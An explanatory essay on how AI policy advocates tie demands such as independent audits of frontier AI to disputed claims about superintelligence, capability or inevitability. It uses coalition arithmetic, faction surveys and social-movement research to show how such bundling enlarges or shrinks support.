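# Argument Bundling in AI Policy: How Disputed Claims Shape Coalitions and Outcomes

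## What argument bundling means and who is fighting over AI policy

Argument bundling means presenting a policy demand as resting on a particular disputed factual claim, so that accepting the demand seems to require accepting the claim. It is common in AI politics, where people who want similar laws often disagree about what the technology can do, where it is heading and whether anyone could slow it down. A legislator who thinks talk of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly everything) is marketing may still want someone to inspect AI companies. Advocates who lead with superintelligence may lose that legislator's vote, or they may win others that a milder argument would not. Much of the evidence about which happens comes from the American fights over AI law since 2023.

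### One demand, two arguments

Two different arguments for independent audits of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can lead to the same law. One is that companies will soon build superintelligent systems that could escape human control, so outsiders must check them first. The other is that a company has a financial interest in passing its own safety tests, and companies in other dangerous industries are not allowed to be the only judges of their own safety.

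The first resembles the argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei starts by saying that AI is advancing "at a lightning pace" and that models that could hardly program at all four years earlier now produce most of the software inside the leading AI firms. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants mandatory testing for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The record of progress is solid, but a listener can dispute the inference from that record to systems that escape control. Some listeners will also distrust Amodei himself, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy.

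Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes the second case. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), based on what Fortune (2026) described as the simple idea that AI companies should not grade their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that the idea holds "whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one". Electricity and the internet were normal technologies, and industries grew up to make electrical products safe and to keep thieves from stealing card details online. The people who built those industries did not have to believe that electricity would cause a global catastrophe. Brundage adds that audits would have poor prospects if they required agreement on everything about AI.

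*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the paper that accompanied the launch, proposes demanding audits that would give outsiders deep access to non-public information and cover a company's internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper lists contributors from more than two dozen organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and the Foundation for American Innovation and the Abundance Institute, two think tanks friendly to the technology industry. This mix suggests that the argument may have brought them together, but a list of contributors can't establish that, since they may simply have known and trusted the people who asked.

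A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress to license independent verification organisations. It points to Boeing, drug trials and company accounts. In each case, an outsider has a say before the public relies on the result.

### The terms

A demand is the specific law, rule or decision that advocates want, and a premise is a statement that an argument needs to reach that demand. A bundled argument has the disputed claim as one of its premises. An unbundled argument is one that people can accept whatever they believe about that claim.

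Unbundled arguments still have premises. The homework argument holds only if self-interest distorts a company's testing, outsiders can test competently and the benefit is worth the cost. A sceptic of regulation may deny all three. So an argument can only be unbundled from a particular claim, in this case the claim that superintelligence is near.

Advocates often have more than one reason for a demand, and how the reasons fit together matters. A joint argument works only for listeners who accept all of its premises. If the argument is "Superintelligence is near, nobody could control it, and audits would catch the danger in time," a listener who rejects any one part has no reason left to support the audits. Alternative arguments are separate reasons for one demand, any one of which is enough. Brundage offers alternative arguments for audits, which are ordinary good practice if AI resembles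 electricity and urgent if it is something more. The two forms are easy to confuse in speech. An advocate who says "we need audits because companies are self-interested and because superintelligence is coming" may intend two sufficient reasons, while the audience hears one argument that depends on both.

Bundling is not a fallacy or necessarily a trick, since the disputed claim may be true and may be the advocate's actual reason for supporting the policy. Removing the claim can also change some of the demands. A legislator who cares only about fraud and faulty products could vote for an audit law with no test for loss of control, but Amodei would consider that a serious omission.

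Argument bundling ties a policy demand to a claim about the world, as in telling senators that China will win unless they pass a moratorium on state AI laws. It differs from putting several policies into one bill, which legislators often do and which ties one demand to others. Supporters of the moratorium did the latter in 2025 when they placed it in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

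Framing is a related but broader concept. In research on social movements, a frame is an account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which draws on that study for its own account of AI narratives, reports that different groups of stakeholders framed their concerns in distinct and often conflicting ways. But a frame does not have to include a disputed factual claim. For example, "Companies should not grade their own homework" assigns blame and proposes a remedy without committing anyone to a forecast.

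### Three disputed claims

Three claims recur in these fights. The first, capability skepticism, is that current AI systems lack real intelligence or usefulness and will not gain much of either. Critics have used it to ask regulators and funders to focus on discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers rather than on hypothetical machines. Current versions of the claim are often narrower. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, attacks the forecast of artificial general intelligence as speculative hype, and objects that mainstream discussion now treats AI's world-changing importance as settled fact. The strong version, that the systems are useless, no longer fits the facts, since the models write most of the code at the companies that build them. One can accept this and still agree with much of Maréchal's argument.

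Bracy wants the American left to win its demands on corporate power and workers' protection. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy argues that conceding that AI is unimportant also hurts the left politically, because the left then cannot build a compelling story around those demands.

The second claim is that AI may soon cause a catastrophe. This includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Advocates have used this claim to argue for measures ranging from mandatory testing, which allows development to continue, to a complete halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on the harms of AI replied that the letter put speculative risks ahead of damage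 the industry was already doing.

The third is the inevitability narrative, the claim that nobody can stop or slow AI, often because a rival such as China would carry on. Opponents of regulation use it to argue against state laws and for a single, lighter federal rule. It can equally support programmes to help people adjust, and Maréchal criticises this use, complaining that the public hears of seismic changes "to which we can only adapt". In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) dispute the premise about China, arguing that AI research is international and that no one country will win a monopoly.

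The strong forms of the first two claims cannot both be true, since a useless technology could not take over the world. The second and third often go together. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and also that competition between states and companies makes it hard to refuse.

### The six factions

In 2023 Schneier and Sanders sorted the debate into three camps: "doomsayers" worried about extinction, "reformers" worried about present injustice, and "warriors" worried about China and national security. By November 2026 Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, counted six camps in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Her field guide covers money and strategy as well as beliefs.

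The Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation entrenches established firms and helps China. Its main demand is preemption, a federal law that would override state laws. Its best-known writer is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to UnHerd, he has called AI possibly the most important and best thing civilisation has created, and he considers the fear that it will kill people a "category error" because AI is mathematics and code. He answers worries about jobs with economic theories of productivity growth.

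According to Gage, the AI Safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that frontier laboratories therefore need binding rules now, with bipartisan support. Its members disagree about how far to go. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to shut down frontier development altogether, but Anthropic, which builds frontier models, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder in the field, do not. Gage writes that some members of the faction see Anthropic as a hypocrite and others see it as the best hope.

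People in AI Ethics start from harms that are already happening. In describing their "reformers", Schneier and Sanders mention racist policing, hiring software that marks down résumés it classifies as feminine, and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for low pay. People in this camp mainly want developers to answer for such harms and regulators to focus on the present. Gage describes AI Ethics and AI Safety as competing for regulators' attention and still bitter from the argument over "TESCREAL", an acronym critics coined for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they see as driving the pursuit of general AI.

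The AI Populists object to who controls AI. Gage writes in an earlier edition of *The AI Factions* that every other faction answers the question "what is AI?", while this one asks who has power. Its organisers see surveillance, deepfakes and job losses as real grievances and also as a way to recruit people for larger demands about wealth. The most prominent of these demands is a moratorium on new data centres, although some in the camp think it is the wrong fight. Another is a "token tax", meant to get the laboratories to negotiate.

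Gage's contrast is a little too neat, because the MAGA Populists, the part of President Trump's base that distrusts the technology industry, also talk a lot about power. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes people who fear for American workers, families and children, and who fear a country controlled by a tiny, unaccountable elite. Their proposals are sometimes vague, especially on labour, but tend to favour limits on minors' access to chatbots and on data centre construction. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is a leading voice among them. Trump disagrees with them. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that he was pushing to stop state rules over the objections of prominent allies. An administration source told Axios, for *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that nobody in Humans First, a group that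 claims to represent the MAGA base, had any influence in the White House.

Pragmatists, in Gage's phrase, "shape bill text, not campaigns". Proposals from two think tanks suggest what they want. Third Way rejects both the "Reckless Optimists", who oppose meaningful oversight, and the "Reactionary Pessimists", who would ban or indefinitely pause AI. It proposes safety guardrails, consumer protection and help for workers while innovation continues. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) argues that this programme is too defensive. Its author, Daniel Castro, would also speed up the adoption of AI in health care, education and transport, and make data centres pay their fair share of electricity costs.

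Some of these differences are hidden because the groups use the same words. Gage notes that "safety" means extinction risk to AI Safety, bias to AI Ethics, and the protection of children to MAGA Populists. To the Tech Right, it means an attempt by big firms to capture the regulator. "Accountability" can mean tests of models or antitrust cases and subpoenas, so two groups that both call for it may not yet have a demand in common.

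### Views on AI are plural

Journalists and participants often reduce the debate to ethics against safety. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call this a false binary in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, though they accept that the stereotypes contain some truth. People near the safety pole generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents nobody can control, while people near the ethics pole think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. Many of their other disagreements, over urgency, money and good faith, follow from this one. But both groups think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals.

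The two-camp picture also leaves out most of the disagreements. Bristow and colleagues list several, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous. Answers may correlate with the ethics and safety poles, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. Left and right each contain people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Bristow and colleagues warn that once opinions line up into two hostile blocks, there are fewer "surprising validators", people who can vouch for a position to those who would not expect to hear it from them.

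They also observe that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together", and they use a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls to separate them. A concept is a general idea that most people can share, and a conception is one detailed version of it. Someone can reject a conception of AI safety that gives general AI a grand place in human history and still accept the concept of AI safety. Unbundling an argument separates the parts of a demand in much the same way.

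Dividing the debate into six factions is better than dividing it into two, but the same objection applies. Organised labour belongs to no single faction. The building trades want the jobs that data centres bring, two unions of teachers and professors fund a group that campaigns against AI-industry money, and actors and writers are fighting separately over consent and pay for training data. Child-safety groups agree that companies must be accountable but disagree about whether websites should check users' ages, which shows that people can share a premise and still want opposite laws. Alliances also shift with the issue. Axios reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

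It is still unclear how much beliefs about AI drive these policy fights. *A guide to the AI tribes* treats worldviews as the force behind the money and the legislation. Justen, who wrote it, discloses working for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. Gage's AI Populists fit that account less well, because their quarrel is with AI's owners. The faction names are most reliable as labels for organised groups with spokespeople and demands, and are a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

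The main fights in which the three claims meet the six factions are, by date:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, and the reply to it.
- 2024 and 2025: California's two bills on frontier AI.
- July 2025: the Senate vote on a moratorium on state AI laws.
- December 2025: President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, which, as Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describe it, directs the administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them.
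- 2026: local votes on data centres, and the November midterm elections.
- 2026: the attempt to write a federal AI law, with the FRONTIER Act among the proposals.

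## How a disputed claim enlarges or shrinks a coalition

The same three reasons can persuade most of an audience or almost none of it, depending on whether listeners must accept all three or only one. Suppose advocates of independent audits for AI companies argue that companies should not audit themselves, that criminals already use AI for fraud, and that AI may soon cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that the first reason persuades 40% of listeners, the second 35% and the third 30%, and that accepting one reason doesn't make a listener more or less likely to accept another.

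A joint argument persuades 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.30 of the audience, or about 4%. If the advocates present the arguments as alternatives, they lose only the people who reject all three, which is 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.70 of the audience, or about 27%. The other 73% support the audits.

### When a claim drives supporters away

The 73% figure is based on the optimistic assumption that an unconvincing reason does no harm. A legislator who wants audits because of fraud could hear the campaign talk about human extinction, decide that its leaders are cranks, and leave.

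Let q be the share of listeners who already support the demand, and p the share who find a new argument persuasive. Some existing supporters will reject the new argument, and r is the fraction of them who walk away because of it. Support then becomes

p + (1 − p)q(1 − r)

The first term is everyone who accepts the new argument, including people who were already on board. The second is the supporters who reject it and stay anyway. The total is higher than q only if

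r < p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

In a group of 1,000 listeners who have heard only the homework and fraud reasons, about 610 would support audits, so q is 61%. The catastrophe argument persuades 300 people, but 183 of them already supported audits, so it adds only 117. The other 427 original supporters reject the argument. The campaign gains supporters overall if fewer than 117 of those 427, or about 27%, leave. Support falls to 51% if half of them leave and to 30% if they all do.

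In this model, r measures how closely the audience ties the claim to the demand. When r is 0, listeners treat the claim as one optional reason among several. When r is 1, nobody who rejects the claim will support the demand, so the coalition shrinks to people who believe the claim. Advocates and their opponents both influence r by how they talk. Opponents can say, for example, that an audit bill is really about science fiction.

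The largest r that a campaign can afford depends heavily on how much support it already has:

| Current support | New claim persuades 10% | New claim persuades 30% | New claim persuades 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | any | any |
| 40% | 17% | 64% | any |
| 61% | 7% | 27% | 64% |
| 80% | 3% | 11% | 25% |

"Any" marks the cases where the claim cannot reduce support, because its believers alone would outnumber the old coalition. A small campaign therefore has much less to lose from a dramatic claim than a campaign with a large majority. An advocacy group could sensibly use a forecast to recruit its first members and later leave it out of testimony to a legislature. Experiments on AI messages can help estimate p, but r is harder to observe because people who leave a campaign seldom explain why.

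### Beliefs that come in packages

The calculation so far treats beliefs as independent, and they often aren't. Suppose everyone who accepts the catastrophe reason also accepts the fraud reason, and everyone who accepts the fraud reason also accepts the homework reason. The three alternative arguments then reach only the 40% of the audience who accept the homework reason, while the joint argument reaches 30% instead of 4%. If the beliefs overlap as little as possible, the alternative arguments reach the whole audience and the joint argument reaches nobody.

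Overlap also changes how many supporters a campaign can lose before the new argument shrinks its coalition. If a is the share of listeners who already support the demand and also accept the new argument, the limit on r becomes (p − a)/(q − a). In the audience of 1,000, that group has 183 people if the two views are independent. If it had 250, the catastrophe argument would bring in only 50 newcomers and put 360 existing supporters at risk, so the coalition would shrink if 14% of those 360 left. If the group were empty, the limit would be 49%. A disputed claim helps a coalition most when it reaches people who don't care about the existing reasons.

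Capability skepticism and fear of catastrophe are an unusual pair, since nobody can hold the strong forms of both. If advocates offered them as alternative reasons for audits, they would together appeal to more people than two compatible claims of the same popularity, because their supporters wouldn't overlap. But everyone who joined because of one claim would reject the other, and might be uncomfortable allying with people who believe it.

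There is some evidence that people come to hold political beliefs in packages. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis used the term "belief overkill" for the way people adjust their beliefs until none counts against the option they favour. In one of his examples, supporters of a ban on nuclear tests thought that testing endangered health, would do little to improve weapons and raised international tension. Opponents usually disagreed on all three points, although the health risks of testing have nothing to do with its military value.

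Baron (2009), in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, looked for the same pattern in American election surveys. In 1972, people's views on abortion were almost uncorrelated with their views on whether the government should guarantee jobs (−0.03). By 2004 that correlation was 0.12, and the correlation between views on abortion and party had risen from −0.05 to 0.19. Baron suggests that opponents of abortion became Republicans and then took on the party's economic views. The surveys can't confirm this because the respondents were different people each year, and some economic conservatives may have adopted the party's line on abortion instead.

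Shortly after the 2004 election, Baron also ran an online experiment in which 171 people each judged 36 pairs of imaginary candidates. In every pair, one candidate took the conservative side on a moral issue such as abortion and the liberal side on another issue such as taxes or fuel efficiency, and the other candidate did the opposite. Participants chose between the candidates and then rated how far each position counted for or against them. Their ratings of a tax or fuel policy depended partly on the moral position of the candidate who proposed it. For each additional point they gave the moral position on a five-point scale, they rated the candidate's other position about 0.09 points more favourably. The other position's effect on ratings of the moral one was only 0.01 and on the edge of statistical significance. Participants rarely reversed their judgment of a position, counting it in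 favour of one candidate and against others. Such reversals made up less than 6% of judgments, but when participants strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the reversals favoured that candidate.

These effects are small, so the simple arithmetic still roughly holds. A correlation of 0.1 between accepting the homework reason and accepting the fraud reason would lower the share who accept at least one from 61% to about 59%. However, single survey questions are noisy, so the true correlations are probably higher than measured, and they may be higher still among activists.

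Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* presents a formal model of how such packages could arise. In the model, people want all their beliefs to be accurate, but they also want to hold certain core beliefs, so they distort related beliefs to fit. If the model is right, someone who joins an audit campaign because of fraud may gradually come to accept the forecast of catastrophe too, and r will fall over time. The opposite could also happen. Baron found that people differ widely in how much conflict they tolerate among their own judgments, and that those who tolerate the least tend to show more belief overkill. If such a supporter finds a claim absurd, they may decide that the audits were a bad idea all along.

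### When the remedy changes the belief

Research on solution aversion suggests that p depends partly on the demand attached to a claim, whereas the formula treats it as a property of the claim alone. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people doubt a problem more when they dislike its best-known remedy, and that this partly explains why Republicans are more sceptical of environmental science.

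Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), the university's own account of the work, describes the main test. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats. But liberals reacted the same way on a different subject, with supporters of gun control more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed answer was looser gun laws.

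A shift from 22% to 55% would matter a great deal to a coalition. Suppose an audience divides evenly on some demand and everyone who accepts the new claim then supports it. A claim that 55% accept cannot reduce support, but one that 22% accept reduces it if more than 28% of the supporters who reject the claim leave. On this view, advocates who call for a complete halt to AI development may find it harder to persuade people of the danger than advocates who call for audits, even if both describe the danger in the same words. This extrapolates from experiments on climate change, air pollution and crime.

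It is also an extrapolation from small samples. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so the two Republican percentages come from only part of one small sample, and the researchers called for larger studies. Some participants may have said they doubted the forecast only to show that they disliked a carbon tax. In *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase*, Henriks reports a similar pattern, in which right-leaning voters worry less about climate impacts when the private costs of climate policy rise.

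Surveys that only compare beliefs with policy preferences don't show which influences the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans, but noted that opposition to the policies could be reducing the belief. The same caution applies to any poll showing that people who fear AI also want to regulate it.

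### Weak reasons beside strong ones

Adding a reason can reduce support even if it offends no one. When people judge a package as a whole, they often average its parts instead of adding them up, so a mildly good item lowers their overall impression. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2011), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, asked 42 people how much they would pay for an iPod Touch and a cover. Those whose package also included one free song offered $177 on average, while those whose package did not offered $242. Another 12 people imagined designing the package to seem valuable, and 11 of them added the song.

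Adding weaker arguments to strong ones may make a case less persuasive, even when the weaker ones have no bearing on the strong ones. Whether smoking makes a car smell, for example, does not change the risk of cancer. *"Top 10" Reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) tested the effect of longer lists using real public-information campaigns. In one test, 34 smokers saw either ten reasons to quit from the US National Institutes of Health or only the two strongest. Those who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for those who saw ten. In a similar test with 107 students, intention to vote was 6.3 among those given three strong reasons and 5.5 among those given an election office's full list of ten. The samples are small, only about 7% of the students who received the voting survey answered it, and nobody checked whether the smokers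 quit or the students voted.

Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, found that extra reasons made an appeal less persuasive only when they were clearly weak. In one of their four experiments, young adults read an advertisement for an annual health check. Their attitude averaged 3.56 on a five-point scale when the advertisement gave one strong reason, the early detection of disease. The average was 3.11 when the advertisement also offered a free video, a glimpse of hospital life and a break from routine, and 4.07 when it instead added three reasons of moderate strength, such as dietary advice. Clearly weak reasons also reduced support for a railway line and for renovating a swimming pool.

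The two groups of researchers do not quite agree. When participants in the smoking study rated the eight lesser reasons to quit one at a time, those reasons averaged 5.8 out of 7 for seriousness, yet they still diluted the best two. The length of the list may be part of the explanation. Either way, the advice to "use every good argument you have" needs more care than it usually gets.

Listeners disagree about how strong a disputed claim is, a complication these experiments mostly avoided. Obermaier and Koch note that an argument's strength varies from one listener to another, and that the promise of fresher breath may persuade a young smoker looking for a partner more than the distant risk of cancer. The strength of the catastrophe forecast varies far more. Some listeners consider it easily the best reason for audits, while others find it so weak that adding it makes the whole case less persuasive.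 Obermaier and Koch also chose unfamiliar topics in which participants had little at stake, and they suspect that people who care about an issue would judge weak arguments differently.

### What a headcount misses

The formula counts every supporter as one, but political campaigns depend on the few who will give time or money. In the audience of 1,000, if 40% of the supporters who reject the catastrophe argument leave, the campaign loses 171 people and gains 117. If each newcomer gives five hours a month because they think their children's lives are at stake, and each person who left would have given one, the smaller coalition does 414 more hours of work a month. Baron suspects that most political argument is meant to prompt action from people who already agree. If so, using a claim with a low p would be quite rational. In a legislative vote, however, a lukewarm supporter counts as much as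 a passionate one.

The calculation also leaves out credibility. Suppose the catastrophe argument drives nobody away, so support rises from 610 to 727, but the forecast later turns out to be wrong. The 117 people who relied on it alone leave, and support returns to 610. But if a quarter of the others also stop trusting the campaign's leaders and leave, support drops to about 460, well below what it would have been if the leaders had never mentioned catastrophe.

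Weaver, Hock and Garcia suggest that a listener who hears one specious argument may conclude that the speaker is unreliable and start to doubt the speaker's sound arguments too. They cite an older experiment by Petty and Cacioppo on a proposed university exam. Students who would have to sit the exam found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine specious ones. Students whom the exam would not affect went by the number of arguments and found the nine more persuasive. If this holds more widely, a long list of doubtful reasons may help collect signatures from people with little at stake but fail to persuade the officials who would have to run an audit system.

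An unpopular forecast can also come true, and then the people who made it gain credibility. Much depends on how precise it was, because people can defend a forecast that something will happen "soon" almost indefinitely, but everyone can see if it hasn't happened "within two years."

Campaigns also try to give each audience the argument it likes. Imagine two groups of equal size. A worker-protection argument persuades 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, and a national-security argument does the reverse. If each group hears only the argument it favours, 60% of people support the demand. If everyone hears both and nobody is put off by an argument they reject, support rises to 64%, because some people in each group are persuaded only by the other group's argument. Of that 64%, 6% accept both arguments and 58% reject one of them. If 7% of the people who reject one argument withdraw their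 support, the gain disappears. Reporters and social media make it hard to keep audiences separate on a public issue. One response is an incompletely theorized agreement, in which partners sign the demand and leave out their reasons.

### How contested the AI claims are

This matters more for some AI claims than for others. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared arguments about AI from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series featuring many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. For each pair, they used the models to judge whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, to look for the premises that clashed.

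The raw totals are misleading, because the researchers compared about nine times as many pairs on existential risk as on human relationships. The last two columns adjust for this:

| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs in disagreement | Clashes found | Clashes per pair compared | Clashes per disagreeing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 7,526 (82%) | 19,499 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 869 (37%) | 1,581 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
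| Human relationships | 1,030 | 265 (26%) | 444 | 0.43 | 1.68 |

Existential risk looks 44 times as contested as AI's effect on relationships by raw count, but only about five times as contested per pair compared and about one and a half times per disagreeing pair. Most of the difference comes from how often optimists and pessimists contradict each other at all. Hopeful and worried guests are usually talking about different things when they discuss jobs and relationships, so both could be right. Their claims about existential risk usually can't both be true, so a coalition that takes a position on it will find it harder to keep both groups.

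The 82% is not an estimate of how often two ordinary people would disagree, because Koçak and colleagues chose only opposing conclusions, the speakers are podcast guests, and the 9,182 pairs reuse fewer than 200 conclusions. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but their check did not cover the later search for clashes.

The typical argument has five premises. If listeners accepted each premise with 80% probability, independently, only about a third would accept all five. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, and his case is a single argument that requires several premises to hold at once. Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and gives three separate arguments for that conclusion, so a listener can reject one and still agree with him.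 This makes his position easier to join, whether or not it is correct.

Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved systems could contain rogue ones, and whether society's past success with countermeasures is any guide. Across the debate on existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements, those that don't depend on another, concern forecasts or causes, and only 11% concern values. That leaves room for demands that people can support before they know whose forecast is right.

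But people who agree on a forecast may still disagree about what to demand. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both told Fridman that AI would eliminate jobs. Altman expected the transition to leave society richer and saw no cause for alarm, while Dalio wanted the government to treat it as an emergency.

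## What earlier social movements show

Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied how campaigners fit their reasons to the people they want to recruit. This research and the histories of a few long campaigns give a rough idea of what happens when activists widen, loosen or replace the reason for a demand. Researchers mostly study movements that grew large enough to notice, so they know more about how coalitions held together than about how often the same methods failed.

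### Fitting a cause to other people's concerns

Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, used the term frame alignment for the work of linking a movement's account of a problem to what possible supporters already believe and care about. They described four ways of doing it, which Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, later defined in a review of the field. An imaginary campaign for AI audits could use all four:

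- Frame bridging connects compatible views that nobody has yet linked. The campaign writes to a consumer group whose members already think carmakers should not certify their own brakes.
- Frame amplification strengthens a value people already hold, often with a slogan such as the one about companies grading their own homework.
- Frame extension takes up issues outside the movement's original concern because possible supporters care about them. The campaign starts to work on children's use of chatbots.
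- Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. Someone who thought of AI as office software comes to see it as a danger.

Bridging requires the least of newcomers because they can join without changing their minds. Transformation is much harder, and an advocate who insists on a disputed claim is attempting it with everyone who rejects that claim.

Two protests in West Berlin are among the best-documented cases of bridging. In 1987, 140 groups called for a demonstration against a visit by President Reagan, and about 50,000 people came. A year later, 133 groups called for a protest against a joint meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and about 80,000 came. The groups included orthodox Marxists, Christians, atheists, anarchists and sections of trade unions. *Mesomobilization Contexts* (Gerhards and Rucht, 1991, a discussion paper published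 as a journal article in 1992) draws on interviews with organisers and compares the joint leaflet for each protest with individual groups' own leaflets.

The joint leaflet against the IMF blamed an unjust world economic order for debt, hunger, war and the destruction of nature. Each group also gave its members its own reason to oppose the IMF. Peace groups argued that injustice leads to wars, and ecologists pointed to rainforest lost to projects financed by the World Bank. Women's groups described how austerity pushed extra work onto women in poor countries. Unions warned that the debt crisis could destroy jobs in Germany too. Neighbourhood groups mainly objected to the traffic controls and closed-off districts they would have to put up with for the bankers.

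These were alternative arguments for marching, but every group in the alliance had also signed the leaflet's diagnosis. Some militant groups marched without signing, partly because they rejected the leaflet's claims. Gerhards and Rucht think its leftist theory probably confined the alliance to the left.

It is hard to say how much the wording contributed. Delegates from some forty groups had been meeting for years, and the Green party supplied money and staff for the IMF campaign. A group's usual work also seems to have mattered more than arguments linking its cause to the campaign's. About 79% of Berlin's known peace groups signed the call against Reagan, but only 5 of its 75 ecological and anti-nuclear groups signed the one against the IMF, despite the argument about rainforests. Gerhards and Rucht expected a broader frame to attract more groups, yet the IMF campaign had the broader frame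 and slightly fewer signatories. They attribute this to the IMF being a newer and more difficult subject for protest. They also measured success by turnout and publicity, not by debt cancellation for poor countries. *Scope Mismatch* (2021) compares campaigns against American military sites and gives another reason for caution, since similar bridging produced movements of very different sizes.

### Disputes over reasons

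Extension is riskier than bridging because it changes the movement that existing members joined. Benford and Snow cite research finding that extension increased disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and turf in the nuclear disarmament movement and in a movement to reform Catholic worship. In the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, the extension came from members, who took up ideas that their leaders disliked, and the movement became less stable.

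Robert Benford's 1993 study of frame disputes examined the disarmament movement in Austin, Texas. Activists who all wanted to prevent nuclear war disagreed about its causes. Some blamed moral decline or runaway technology, while others blamed the defence industry, capitalism, the United States, the Soviet Union or both governments. They also argued about remedies and about how to present the danger so that the most people would act. Arguments over presentation can divide people who otherwise agree. For example, two researchers may both expect superintelligence to be dangerous but disagree about whether to tell a Senate committee.

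Benford found such disputes throughout the movement and concluded that they both helped and harmed it. The study covers one city and doesn't show how many supporters the movement lost over any particular dispute. In related work on the same movement, he found that activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and kept going by appealing to duty. These were committed activists, and the public may react differently, but volunteers who are told that catastrophe is near could plausibly come to feel the same way.

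### How much partners need to agree

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews research on why coalitions form, last and succeed. It identifies five things that help them form: personal ties, suitable organisational structures, compatible beliefs and identities, outside threats or opportunities, and resources. For example, past collaborations and the personal ties of just five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American war in Iraq.

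Many studies have found that ideological differences keep organisations apart. But Haydu, in a 2012 study of the campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century, concluded that such differences helped to broaden the coalition. Western farmers in the Farmers' Alliance saw adulterated food as a threat from eastern big business. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union argued that impure food produced diseased appetites and so led to drinking, while the National Consumers' League appealed to women's role as protectors of the household.

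Van Dyke and Amos reconcile the findings by looking at how closely the partners work together. A loose alliance needs little shared ideology, but organisations that meet often and plan events together need more. In the Netherlands, arguments over strategy and framing made it harder for a formal anti-war coalition to mobilise people. The Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) similarly recommends single-issue "coalitions of convenience" for quick mobilisation more than for long-term coordination. Van Dyke and Amos's explanation is sensible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

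Groups sometimes change their arguments to win partners. The temperance union did not work with American suffragists at first, because the two had conflicting ideas about the roles of men and women. They began to cooperate after suffragists started to argue that women had special knowledge that politics needed. The Ogoni people of Nigeria mainly wanted autonomy, but they played down that goal and talked about pollution and economic exploitation instead. This helped them gain two powerful allies, Greenpeace and Amnesty International, though not in their campaign for autonomy.

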